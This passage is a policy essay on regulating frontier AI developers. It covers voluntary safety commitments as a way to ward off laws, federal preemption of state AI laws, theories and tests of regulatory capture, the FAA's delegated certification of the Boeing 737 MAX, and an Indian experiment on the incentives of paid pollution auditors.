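- If the industry adopts six, a law would add only four, worth $40 million. The public no longer gains by campaigning, and the industry pays $48 million instead of $90 million.

The public gets four fewer measures but saves the cost of the campaign, so in this example it is no worse off than if it had fought for the law. In the full model, it is better off. Early restraint makes companies fight harder against further rules, but it also reduces what the public needs to spend, and a campaign would end with more total protection than if companies had done nothing. This result holds only if each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. Maxwell and colleagues also show that a lobbying contest produces weaker rules than is best for society,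 partly because members of a large public rely on one another to do the lobbying.

The more a campaign costs, the less companies have to offer. If the cost in the example fell to $20 million, the industry would have to adopt eight measures. If it rose to $70 million, three would be enough, and at $100 million the industry would not have to adopt any. Preempting state law would probably raise the cost, because campaigners who could have sought a law in California or New York would have to win in Congress. A moratorium could therefore weaken future commitments as well as the laws that enforce existing ones.

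#### The evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the government didn't regulate those chemicals. From 1987, a federal law did require companies to report their releases, and the government first published the figures in June 1989. The reports made it easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting.

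The researchers compared states, measuring the threat of regulation by membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States with more members per resident had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. Pollution can also affect how many people join these groups, so the researchers used a statistical method meant to separate the two effects.

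In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of the same 17 chemicals, with no penalty for refusing. Those releases fell by 42% over the next three years, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the voluntary program signaled a greater threat of federal rules.

The pattern fits their theory but doesn't prove it. Companies in states with many environmentalists may have been responding to customers, neighbors or bad publicity. There are also no figures from before the reporting law, so nobody can tell how fast releases were already falling.

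#### Whether the model fits AI promises

The model assumes that the public can see what companies have done and that the companies can't undo it. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment comes close to meeting both conditions. An AI developer can drop a promise much more easily, and outsiders often can't check whether the developer is keeping it. If the industry in the example abandoned its six measures after the campaigners stopped, the public would lose the $60 million those measures were worth and would have to start campaigning again. The finding that both sides gain therefore doesn't apply well to promises like the September commitment.

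That commitment does resemble the model in another way. Each company would prefer to leave the restraint that keeps regulation away to its competitors. Maxwell and colleagues find that companies can for this reason prevent a law in more situations when they act together, and argue that antitrust policy should allow such coordination. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the September pact, so they could benefit from any reduction in pressure for regulation without making the same promises.

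The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 have not prevented state laws on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois all legislated afterwards. OpenAI has openly offered the federal government cooperation in return for preemption. In March 2025 it proposed a "voluntary partnership" between the government and the industry that would also protect AI companies from burdensome state laws (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* described this as an exchange in which companies would share data with the federal government and receive relief from 781 pending state bills. Such a deal would go further than the companies' strategy in the model, because campaigners could no longer win a state law however much they spent.

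### State laws that lead industry to Congress

Companies that would prefer no regulation may still ask for a federal law once states begin to pass their own. In *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), DeShazo and Freeman call this defensive preemption. They trace the idea to a 1985 article by Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, who argued that carmakers and the soft coal industry helped bring about the first major federal air pollution laws because they feared inconsistent and increasingly strict state rules.

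California was already regulating car emissions in 1965, when Congress passed what the National Academies describe as its first law giving the federal government power to set standards for new vehicles. California kept its own rules, and carmakers complained about having to meet different standards in different markets, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*. In 1967 Congress barred every other state from setting emission standards for new cars. California could continue as long as its standards were at least as strict as the federal ones.

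The exception nearly failed. A House committee removed it, but California's representatives from both parties persuaded the full House to restore it by a wide margin, according to Stanford's history of the dispute. *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, a 1970 law review article, still called the preemption provision "misguided" and said it severely restricted states facing an urgent problem. Congress later let other states copy California's standards, and about a dozen did. Carmakers faced two sets of rules instead of fifty, and California could keep trying stricter rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act makes no such exception for California.

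Historians of environmental law disagree about whether industry played the main role. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* argues that heavily developed states wanted national minimum standards to keep less developed states from gaining an advantage by regulating less. Both explanations could be true of the same law, since it could set the minimum that industrial states wanted while also limiting how strict states could be, as carmakers wanted.

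DeShazo and Freeman expected the same thing to happen with climate change. State rules had led industry to seek a uniform national law, and environmental groups also wanted one because the state rules didn't go far enough. They predicted that Congress would probably soon create a market in emission permits, but it never did. Defensive preemption therefore explains who asks for a federal law better than it predicts whether Congress will pass one, which is a reason for caution about the frontier AI bills.

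#### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

By 2026 OpenAI had changed its approach. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer proposed that states first pass laws that "mirror one another", creating a national standard in practice that Congress could then build on. The common elements would be a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane wants the federal government to take charge of testing the most advanced models and warns states against adding requirements that would produce a patchwork.

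The carmakers asked Congress to protect them from differing state laws. OpenAI is trying to make the state laws similar before Congress acts, which gives it two chances to influence the text. The plan also weakens one argument for preemption, because a company that faces matching state laws has less need for a federal law to displace them. But if Congress adopted the common text as a ceiling, the rules that three states could agree on in 2026 would become the most that any state could require.

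OpenAI supports some state regulation. According to The Next Web, it asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Lehane writes that state laws will not all be identical and that states should keep experimenting in areas such as youth protection.

Anthropic supported SB 53, and in August it reportedly opposed displacing state safety laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong. But in October, according to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft federal bill that would preempt SB 53. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team said the company would revise the draft's preemption language. Even a company that backs a state law may seek a federal one once other states pass similar laws.

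### Broken promises as consumer deception

The FTC's ban on deceptive practices can apply to a company that tells customers about a safety test it never runs, and states have similar laws. Officials could prove deception more easily if the claim appeared in a sales brochure than if it appeared in a technical document that few customers read.

The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026, and a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long. With both marketing materials and safety records, investigators could compare what a company told its customers with what it did. The FTC also planned to demand documents from outside AI organizations and testimony from executives.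 By the end of the month, it had sent such demands to Anthropic executives.

A subpoena only gathers evidence, and the FTC could close the investigation without accusing anyone. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

Preempting state law would not reduce the FTC's authority, because the FTC acts under federal law. It could reduce a state attorney general's power, depending on the preemption statute's savings clause, but the clauses in the 2025 moratorium and the July FRONTIER Act would normally protect that power.

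Even where it survives, deception law shares a weakness with SB 53's penalties, since it gives a company a reason to promise less.

### What happens if a developer skips a promised test

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue states in its safety framework and its sales material that an outside laboratory will test each new model for the ability to help make biological weapons. The developer falls behind schedule and releases a model without the test, but nobody is hurt. The table shows who could act under four versions of the law.

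| | Who could act | Largest likely penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Law in early December 2026 | California's Attorney General under SB 53; the FTC and state attorneys general if customers were misled | $1 million under SB 53; up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law; usually an order instead of a fine from the FTC |
| Moratorium with no federal duties | The FTC and state attorneys general, but only if customers were misled | The same consumer-law penalties; nothing for breaking the framework itself |
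| Federal ceiling with duties, like the July FRONTIER Act | The federal government, or a state attorney general suing under the federal law; also the FTC and the states for deception | $1 million for each day of a continuing violation, plus consumer-law penalties |
| Federal floor with the same duties | The same officials, and California under SB 53 if it survives | The federal and consumer-law penalties, and possibly SB 53's $1 million as well |

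New York's Attorney General could also act from January 2027 and Illinois's from 2028, unless Congress displaced their laws.

The developer could owe more under consumer law than under SB 53. California courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so misleading 10,000 customers could bring a penalty of up to $25 million. But the state would have to prove deception, while under SB 53 it would only need to show that the developer promised the test and didn't do it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can order the company to stop, and each violation of that order can cost more than $50,000.

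The moratorium would also make the skipped test harder to discover. Bullock points out that state whistleblower laws already protect employees who report illegal conduct. But without SB 53, skipping the test would be illegal only if it deceived customers, so an employee who reported it would have less certain protection. And a developer could remove the promise from its framework and advertising before releasing the model, leaving officials with little to enforce.

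Under a federal ceiling, the annual audit would give someone outside the company a reason to look for the missing test. If the violation continued for 30 days, the federal penalty could reach $30 million. Minimum federal requirements might also make the test compulsory, regardless of what the developer had promised. But none of these protections would apply until the federal framework duties began, at least a year after the July bill displaced the state laws. If the developer skipped the test in the interim, it would be in nearly the same legal position as under a moratorium.

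A federal floor would avoid that gap if the state laws stayed in force until the federal duties began. But it could also allow two governments to punish the same failure, so Congress would need to decide whether a developer should pay both penalties.

### A trial run or a substitute for law

Voluntary commitments can serve as a trial run that shows legislators which practices work, so that the eventual law contains fewer mistakes. The 2023 commitments fit this description because the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. After signing the September 2026 commitment, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

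Voluntary commitments can also serve as a substitute for legislation. The companies get credit for acting responsibly, legislators feel less pressure to act, and the promises can lapse once public attention moves on. OpenAI's 2025 proposal fits this description better, because companies would also get relief from state law.

So far, the commitments have worked more like a trial run for legislation in the states than in Congress, which has passed no frontier law since the first companies signed in July 2023. The commitments alone don't explain Congress's inaction. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that agreement was "elusive", Duball reported.

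The September commitment could still become a legal requirement, as safety frameworks did. From January 2027, New York's new office could try to use its rulemaking power to require the internal control team or the board committee that six companies have already promised, unless Congress preempts the state's law first.

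## What regulatory capture is and how to tell whether it has happened

New York's new office will write rules for a few very large companies, and those companies will help fund the office. Since the 1950s, political scientists and economists have studied how an agency in that position can end up working for the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture.

Many people use the term more loosely, to mean only that a company got what it wanted. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) calls the idea "much-abused", and *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (Yackee, 2013) finds that scholars have no clear, shared definition of capture and no common way to identify it. They also disagree about how capture happens.

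### Agencies that weaken with age

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the commission's existence would satisfy the public's demand for supervision, and that the older it got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things".

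The political scientist Marver Bernstein developed this idea into a general theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which describes an agency's life cycle of "gestation", "youth", "maturity" and "old age". A reform movement wins a law, and the young agency enforces it with enthusiasm but little experience. Then the public loses interest, while the companies keep sending lawyers to every hearing. The agency learns to avoid conflict with them and eventually sees protecting the industry as its job.

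In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein complained that scholars had "freely generalized" about industries capturing their regulators but had rarely published in-depth studies of it. Meier and Plumlee's *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (1978) followed eight agencies over their entire lifetimes, and the results went against Bernstein's theory.

*A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) offered an explanation of capture that doesn't depend on the agency's age. It argued that politicians respond to groups that vote on an issue. When the public stops voting on it, only the industry is left to reward politicians, and the agency drifts toward the industry. If the public becomes interested again, the agency can recover. Weingast tested this on budgets in five areas of regulation, reasoning that an agency needs more money to protect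 scattered consumers than to serve an organized industry. His explanation did better than the older theories in four areas, but neither his nor the older ones worked for the Food and Drug Administration. He called his results tentative.

### Regulation that an industry wants

Bernstein thought that industries took over agencies meant to restrain them. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually wanted the regulation in the first place, and that it is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit.

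A government can force people to do things, which a company can't. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power: obtaining cash subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and having the government fix prices. Cash subsidies are less attractive because new companies will enter the industry to claim a share. Control over entry avoids this problem. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which decided who could run an airline between states, had not let a single new major carrier start since its creation in 1938.

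He also tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from railroads. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. The three factors together explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

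This is weaker support than it seems, because a state acting only in the public interest would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. The rules in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain as serving the public. They limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if the truck served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler's second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave results that he called "not robust". A ProMarket article marking the paper's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming as the first of the paper's weaknesses.

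Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, Posner (2014) uses "capture" only for cases where companies have fought an agency and won. If the legislature meant to help the companies all along, he argues, the agency is doing what it was told, and the fault lies with the law.

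### Why a few companies can outbid millions of people

In Stigler's theory, voters in a democracy put up with laws that cost them money because small groups find it much easier to organize than large ones. ProMarket (2021) traces this idea to the economist Mancur Olson.

Stigler's figures for the limits on oil imports show how unequal the stakes can be. The limits cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices and were worth as much to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash. The country had roughly 200 million people, so each lost about $25. If 100 oil companies had shared the gain equally, each would have gained $25 million.

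If every company spends $1 million a year defending the limits, which is 4% of what it gains, the industry has $100 million for lobbying and campaign contributions. If one consumer in a thousand gives $10 to fight the limits, their side has $2 million. The industry outspends consumers fifty to one, even though consumers lose twice as much as the industry gains.

Consumers could easily win if each gave a dollar. But one person's dollar would make no noticeable difference, and that person would benefit from a victory without paying. Even learning that the limits exist might take more time than $25 is worth. Each company is also tempted to let the others pay, but because there are so few companies and each has so much at stake, they can more easily notice and pressure one that holds back.

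Elections don't fully solve the problem, because a legislator who turns down industries' requests makes determined enemies, while the people who benefit may never hear about the refusals.

By this reasoning, frontier developers should organize easily because there are few of them. But companies in a small industry can still disagree about what they want, as Anthropic and OpenAI did over SB 53 in 2025.

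### Why regulators also weigh consumers

Regulated prices are often lower than a monopoly would charge, which suggests that industries don't always win. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at the University of Chicago, explained why in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, the regulator seeks as much political support as possible, and consumers as well as industry can give or withhold it. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* describes the result as a balance between competing interests, where any change would reduce the regulator's support.

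Suppose a regulator must balance support from an industry against support from its consumers. The product costs $10 to make, 12 million people would buy it at that price, and each extra dollar drives away a million of them. A monopoly would charge $16. For each dollar consumers lose, the regulator loses half as much support as it gains for each dollar the industry gains.

| Price the regulator allows | Industry profit | Loss to consumers | Regulator's net support |
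|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| $12 | $20 million | $22 million | 9 |
| $14 | $32 million | $40 million | 12 |
| $16 | $36 million | $54 million | 9 |

The regulator chooses $14. Raising the price from $14 to $16 would bring the industry only $4 million more and cost consumers another $14 million, so even poorly organized consumers can stop it. The regulator would choose $10 if it gave consumers' losses the same weight as the industry's gains, and $16 if it ignored those losses entirely.

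Capture in Peltzman's model is therefore a matter of degree. Anything that gives consumers' losses more weight, such as a newspaper investigation or a close election, makes the regulator favor the industry less, without anyone having to replace the agency.

### How influence reaches a regulator

Money and elections are the most familiar channel of capture. Stigler wrote that an industry seeking favorable regulation must give a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions or jobs for party workers. Politicians can then write the industry's wishes into law or pressure an agency. Companies can also use threats. A regulator who wants to serve the public may still back down if a company can keep the agency in court for years or persuade legislators to cut its budget.

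Staff also move between agencies and the companies they regulate. Mark Green and Ralph Nader warned in 1973 that this "regular personnel interchange" can compromise a regulator's independent judgment (reprinted in Technology Liberation Front, 2010). An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and a former official can use friendships at the agency to help a new employer.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measures the value of those friendships by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyists brought in immediately fell by 24% and stayed down. They still knew as much about Congress and its procedures, so clients had evidently been paying for their connection to the senator.

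The study concerns legislators, not agencies, and doesn't show that the clients got the policies they wanted. Movement between government and industry can also improve regulation. An agency that hires nobody from AI companies will struggle to understand their models, and an official who wants a well-paid job later may try to impress employers by being a tough and skillful investigator.

A regulator can be captured without receiving any favors if it depends on the industry for information. It often has to ask companies how their technology works, what could go wrong and what a safeguard would cost. Without lying, the companies can answer fully when the facts help them and slowly when they don't. Bernstein noted in 1961 that when a technology is new and changing fast, the line between regulating an industry and promoting it can blur or disappear. Frontier AI fits that description well, which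 is a reason to give regulators their own testing staff.

Finally, regulators may come to share the industry's outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, whose status they admire or whom they know socially. A banking regulator who went to the same university as the bankers, respects their success and sees them at parties may sincerely come to believe that what is good for banks is good for the country. A ban on gifts or a waiting period before taking an industry job would do little to prevent this.

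### Keeping out rivals or weakening the rules

Stigler worried mostly about regulation that protects established companies from competition. A rule can have this effect without mentioning competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The costly banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

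The leaked draft of Trump's December 2025 order blames regulatory capture for SB 53, apparently meaning this kind. But the law does little to keep out new competitors, because its penalties apply only to large developers.

An industry can also use its influence to weaken regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture and think that most accusations of capture in recent decades have been about it. An agency may write a weak rule, stop enforcing a strong one, or decide that a problem lies outside its authority. Companies may also be able to choose the most lenient of several regulators. Companies agree more easily on weakening rules than on creating a barrier to entry, because weaker rules save all of them money.

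Carpenter and Moss also include preemption among the tools of corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that states could not apply their mortgage laws to federally chartered banks and thrifts. A federal AI agency with the power to displace state law could similarly block state AI laws. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can judge the legislature at repeated elections. A preemption clause that Congress passed would therefore be harder to call capture than an agency's later decision to interpret it more broadly.

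### Bootleggers and Baptists

Self-interested companies often want the same rule as people with no money at stake. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "Bootleggers and Baptists" in a 1983 article, after the supporters of laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. Politicians could give the Baptists' reasons in public and please both groups.

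The alliance can win a law that neither group could have won alone, and it can also change what the law requires. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) describes how environmental groups and eastern coal producers supported the federal clean air rules of the late 1970s. The rules effectively required new power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while the eastern producers, whose coal was high in sulfur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. A limit on total emissions could have cut pollution more cheaply, but it would not have helped the eastern mines.

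A bootlegger's support is therefore a reason to read a rule's details closely. The rule might still be good, though the Baptists' sincerity doesn't prove that it is.

### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler suggested that researchers could work out a law's real purpose from its effects, by looking at who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss reject this. Almost any regulation shifts money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They would require a claim of capture to do three things:

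- give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it is wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Olney's letter, which scholars have quoted for decades as evidence that the railroads captured the ICC, fails this test. It shows only what one interested lawyer expected to happen, not what the commission later did or why.

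An industry's support for a rule isn't enough either. Suppose the largest frontier developer supports a bill requiring every developer to commission a $5 million safety audit each year. The company already pays for such an audit, so the bill would add nothing to its costs but would burden its rivals.

In one version of events, legislators wrote the bill before they heard from the company, and the audits prevent accidents that would cost far more than the audits do. The company profits from a good law, which is not regulatory capture. In another version, the first draft exempted small developers because auditing them would cost more than it was worth. The company's lobbyists got the exemption removed, and company emails show that the aim was to drive a competitor out of business. This second case would meet all three requirements for capture. The company could issue the same press release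 in both cases, so an investigator would need the earlier drafts, the lobbying records and an estimate of what the audits achieve to tell them apart.

### Whether the standard is too strict

In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, his review of the book for The New Rambler, Philip Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. He also notes that Carpenter and Moss can't name a case that clearly meets it. They think the CAB comes closest. Critics of the board, including a senior Justice Department official who testified to the Senate in 1975, said it used its discretion to favor the airlines. But Carpenter and Moss say proof that the airlines intended and caused the shift in their favor is still hard to find.

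The requirement of intent causes most of the difficulty, because companies rarely write down a plan to subvert their regulator, and outsiders seldom see it if they do. The requirement also excludes much of what Kwak describes. If banking regulators come to think like bankers because they work closely with them, the public may be just as badly off as if the banks had planned it. Carpenter and Moss's definition counts this as capture only if the banks set out to shape how regulators think.

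Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases of capture because they think false accusations are the more common mistake. They also think false accusations are harmful, since people who believe an agency is captured often want to abolish it. Their standard makes sense for a historian deciding whether to accuse an agency, but it is too strict for a legislator designing a new one. A legislator can forbid auditors to take jobs with the developers they audit without first proving that a developer has ever used the prospect of a job to influence an auditor.

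The response should also depend on how bad the capture is. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. Suppose a safety rule costs $40 million and would prevent $100 million of harm each year. If lobbying weakens the rule so that it prevents only $60 million of harm, the public still gains $20 million a year and capture is weak. If the rule prevents only $30 million, the public loses $10 million a year and capture is strong.

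In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. Weak capture calls for repairs, such as closing the loophole that the lobbyists won. Even strong capture doesn't always justify deregulation. If an industry has made a safety rule ineffective, repealing the rule would give the industry the rest of what it wanted, so it may be better to replace it with one that works.

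## Safety checks by people the company pays: aircraft certification and AI audits

Under the main federal AI bills, private auditors would do much of the safety checking while a small government office supervised them. Aviation has long worked similarly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it lets the manufacturer's own employees make many of the findings on its behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, several groups of investigators examined this arrangement.

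### How the FAA delegates its work

Long before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers who worked for the manufacturer but dealt directly with FAA staff on approvals. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a company choose its own people and manage them as a unit. The FAA supervises the unit instead of each engineer. Boeing received its authorization in 2009.

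The manufacturer first writes certification plans, which explain how it will prove that each part of a design meets the safety rules. The FAA then decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. For a delegated finding, members of the company's unit review the evidence and approve it in the FAA's name. Once all the findings are complete, the FAA certifies the design.

Having company employees do safety checks saves the government money. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The company's engineers also know the design best. But they greatly outnumber the officials who oversee them. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had roughly 40 staff.

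### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

The first version of MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. Two different kinds of sensor had to detect the maneuver, and the software could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees at a time. After Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, the software could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, repeatedly, based on a reading from a single sensor.

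Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. It first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a timeline by the Transportation Department's Inspector General (2020). Boeing's unit also approved the safety assessment of the flight controls, which covered MCAS.

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed but presented it as a small addition to an older system. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee (2020), quotes minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting that explain why. Employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

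Some of the FAA's test pilots knew that Boeing had expanded its MCAS software in 2016, but the engineers responsible for certification and the officials who set pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not. In the month of the expansion, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

The House staff also found that Boeing did not disclose the result of a 2012 simulator test. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". The company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four members of Boeing's unit, who were supposed to represent the FAA, knew about the test and did not report it.

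On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly set off MCAS until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

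The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across different groups, and that nobody at the agency had assessed the system as a whole. The panel thought even extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed involved, which in this case it hadn't.

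### Whether Boeing had captured the FAA

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test first requires a specific account of the public interest, which is easy to give here. One broken sensor should not be able to crash an airliner, and the FAA should understand any system that could let that happen.

It is harder to show that policy moved away from that interest. Delegation clearly grew, and the House staff described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. In one, engineers wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against fragments from a failing engine, but managers accepted Boeing's design without it. However, US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, so more delegation did not obviously make flying more dangerous. A committee of outside experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary also concluded in January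 2020 that the certification system was sound. Neither point is conclusive, because pilot training and air traffic control also affect the safety record, and the system the committee endorsed had approved the MAX before its two fatal crashes.

The evidence of intent is strong, but it mostly concerns deception. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the next year. A regulator that doesn't know what a company is hiding may be careless or understaffed without being captured. Manufacturers also lobbied for more delegation, and in October 2018 Congress passed a law that encouraged it. The FAA had already certified the MAX in March 2017, so that law could not have caused the failure.

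A shortage of staff and expertise explains MCAS better. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, many of them inexperienced. The Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) added that the office's engineers were struggling to do their own certification work while also supervising Boeing's. The FAA had no good method for focusing them on the greatest risks.

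A shortage of engineers doesn't explain the rudder cable case, in which FAA engineers had found the problem and their managers sided with the company. That case looks more like capture, though proving it would require evidence of the managers' reasons. Shortages and capture can also reinforce each other. An agency without enough engineers has to rely on the company to tell it what matters, and a company that benefits from this has little reason to lobby for a larger agency budget.

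### After the crashes

Congress changed the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer chooses for its unit and provide advisers whom unit members can consult directly. It may not delegate findings on critical new features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. The act also makes it illegal to interfere with unit members' work for the FAA.

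The members still depend on the manufacturer for their pay. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit to reduce interference by managers, but found that the company could still retaliate against members through their salaries or by ranking them higher for furloughs.

A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door opening had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. Because this was a manufacturing failure, it provides little evidence about delegated design approval, but it is relevant to supervision. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not properly trained and overseen its workers, and that the FAA had failed to catch repeated problems in the company's records and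 production.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. The agency said a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, even though the member thought the plane did not meet the standards. The alleged pressure came almost three years after the reform act banned such interference.

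The FAA has nevertheless kept the system. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, but in September 2025 it returned part of that job, letting Boeing issue the certificates in alternate weeks. It also renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years from June 2025, so Boeing employees can continue to make findings for the government.

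### The experiment in Gujarat

The 737 MAX can't show how much it matters who pays an inspector, because nobody knows what independent inspectors would have found. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that comes closer to an answer.

Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Normally the factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They left about half under the normal rules and changed four things for the rest:

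- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other engineers returned to a random sample of sites to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers then sent their own teams to measure pollution at factories in both groups.

Under the normal rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers' measurements indicated that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

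Some auditors worked for factories in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully on the factories under the new rules. The difference therefore came from the incentives, and the state didn't have to find more honest auditors.

Factories with the new kind of audit also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences among factories. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. More honest reports probably would not have reduced pollution if the regulator had never punished anyone.

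The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might do little without the repeat measurements, or the other way around. The state found the results convincing enough to start assigning auditors at random in 2015.

### Who hires the AI auditor

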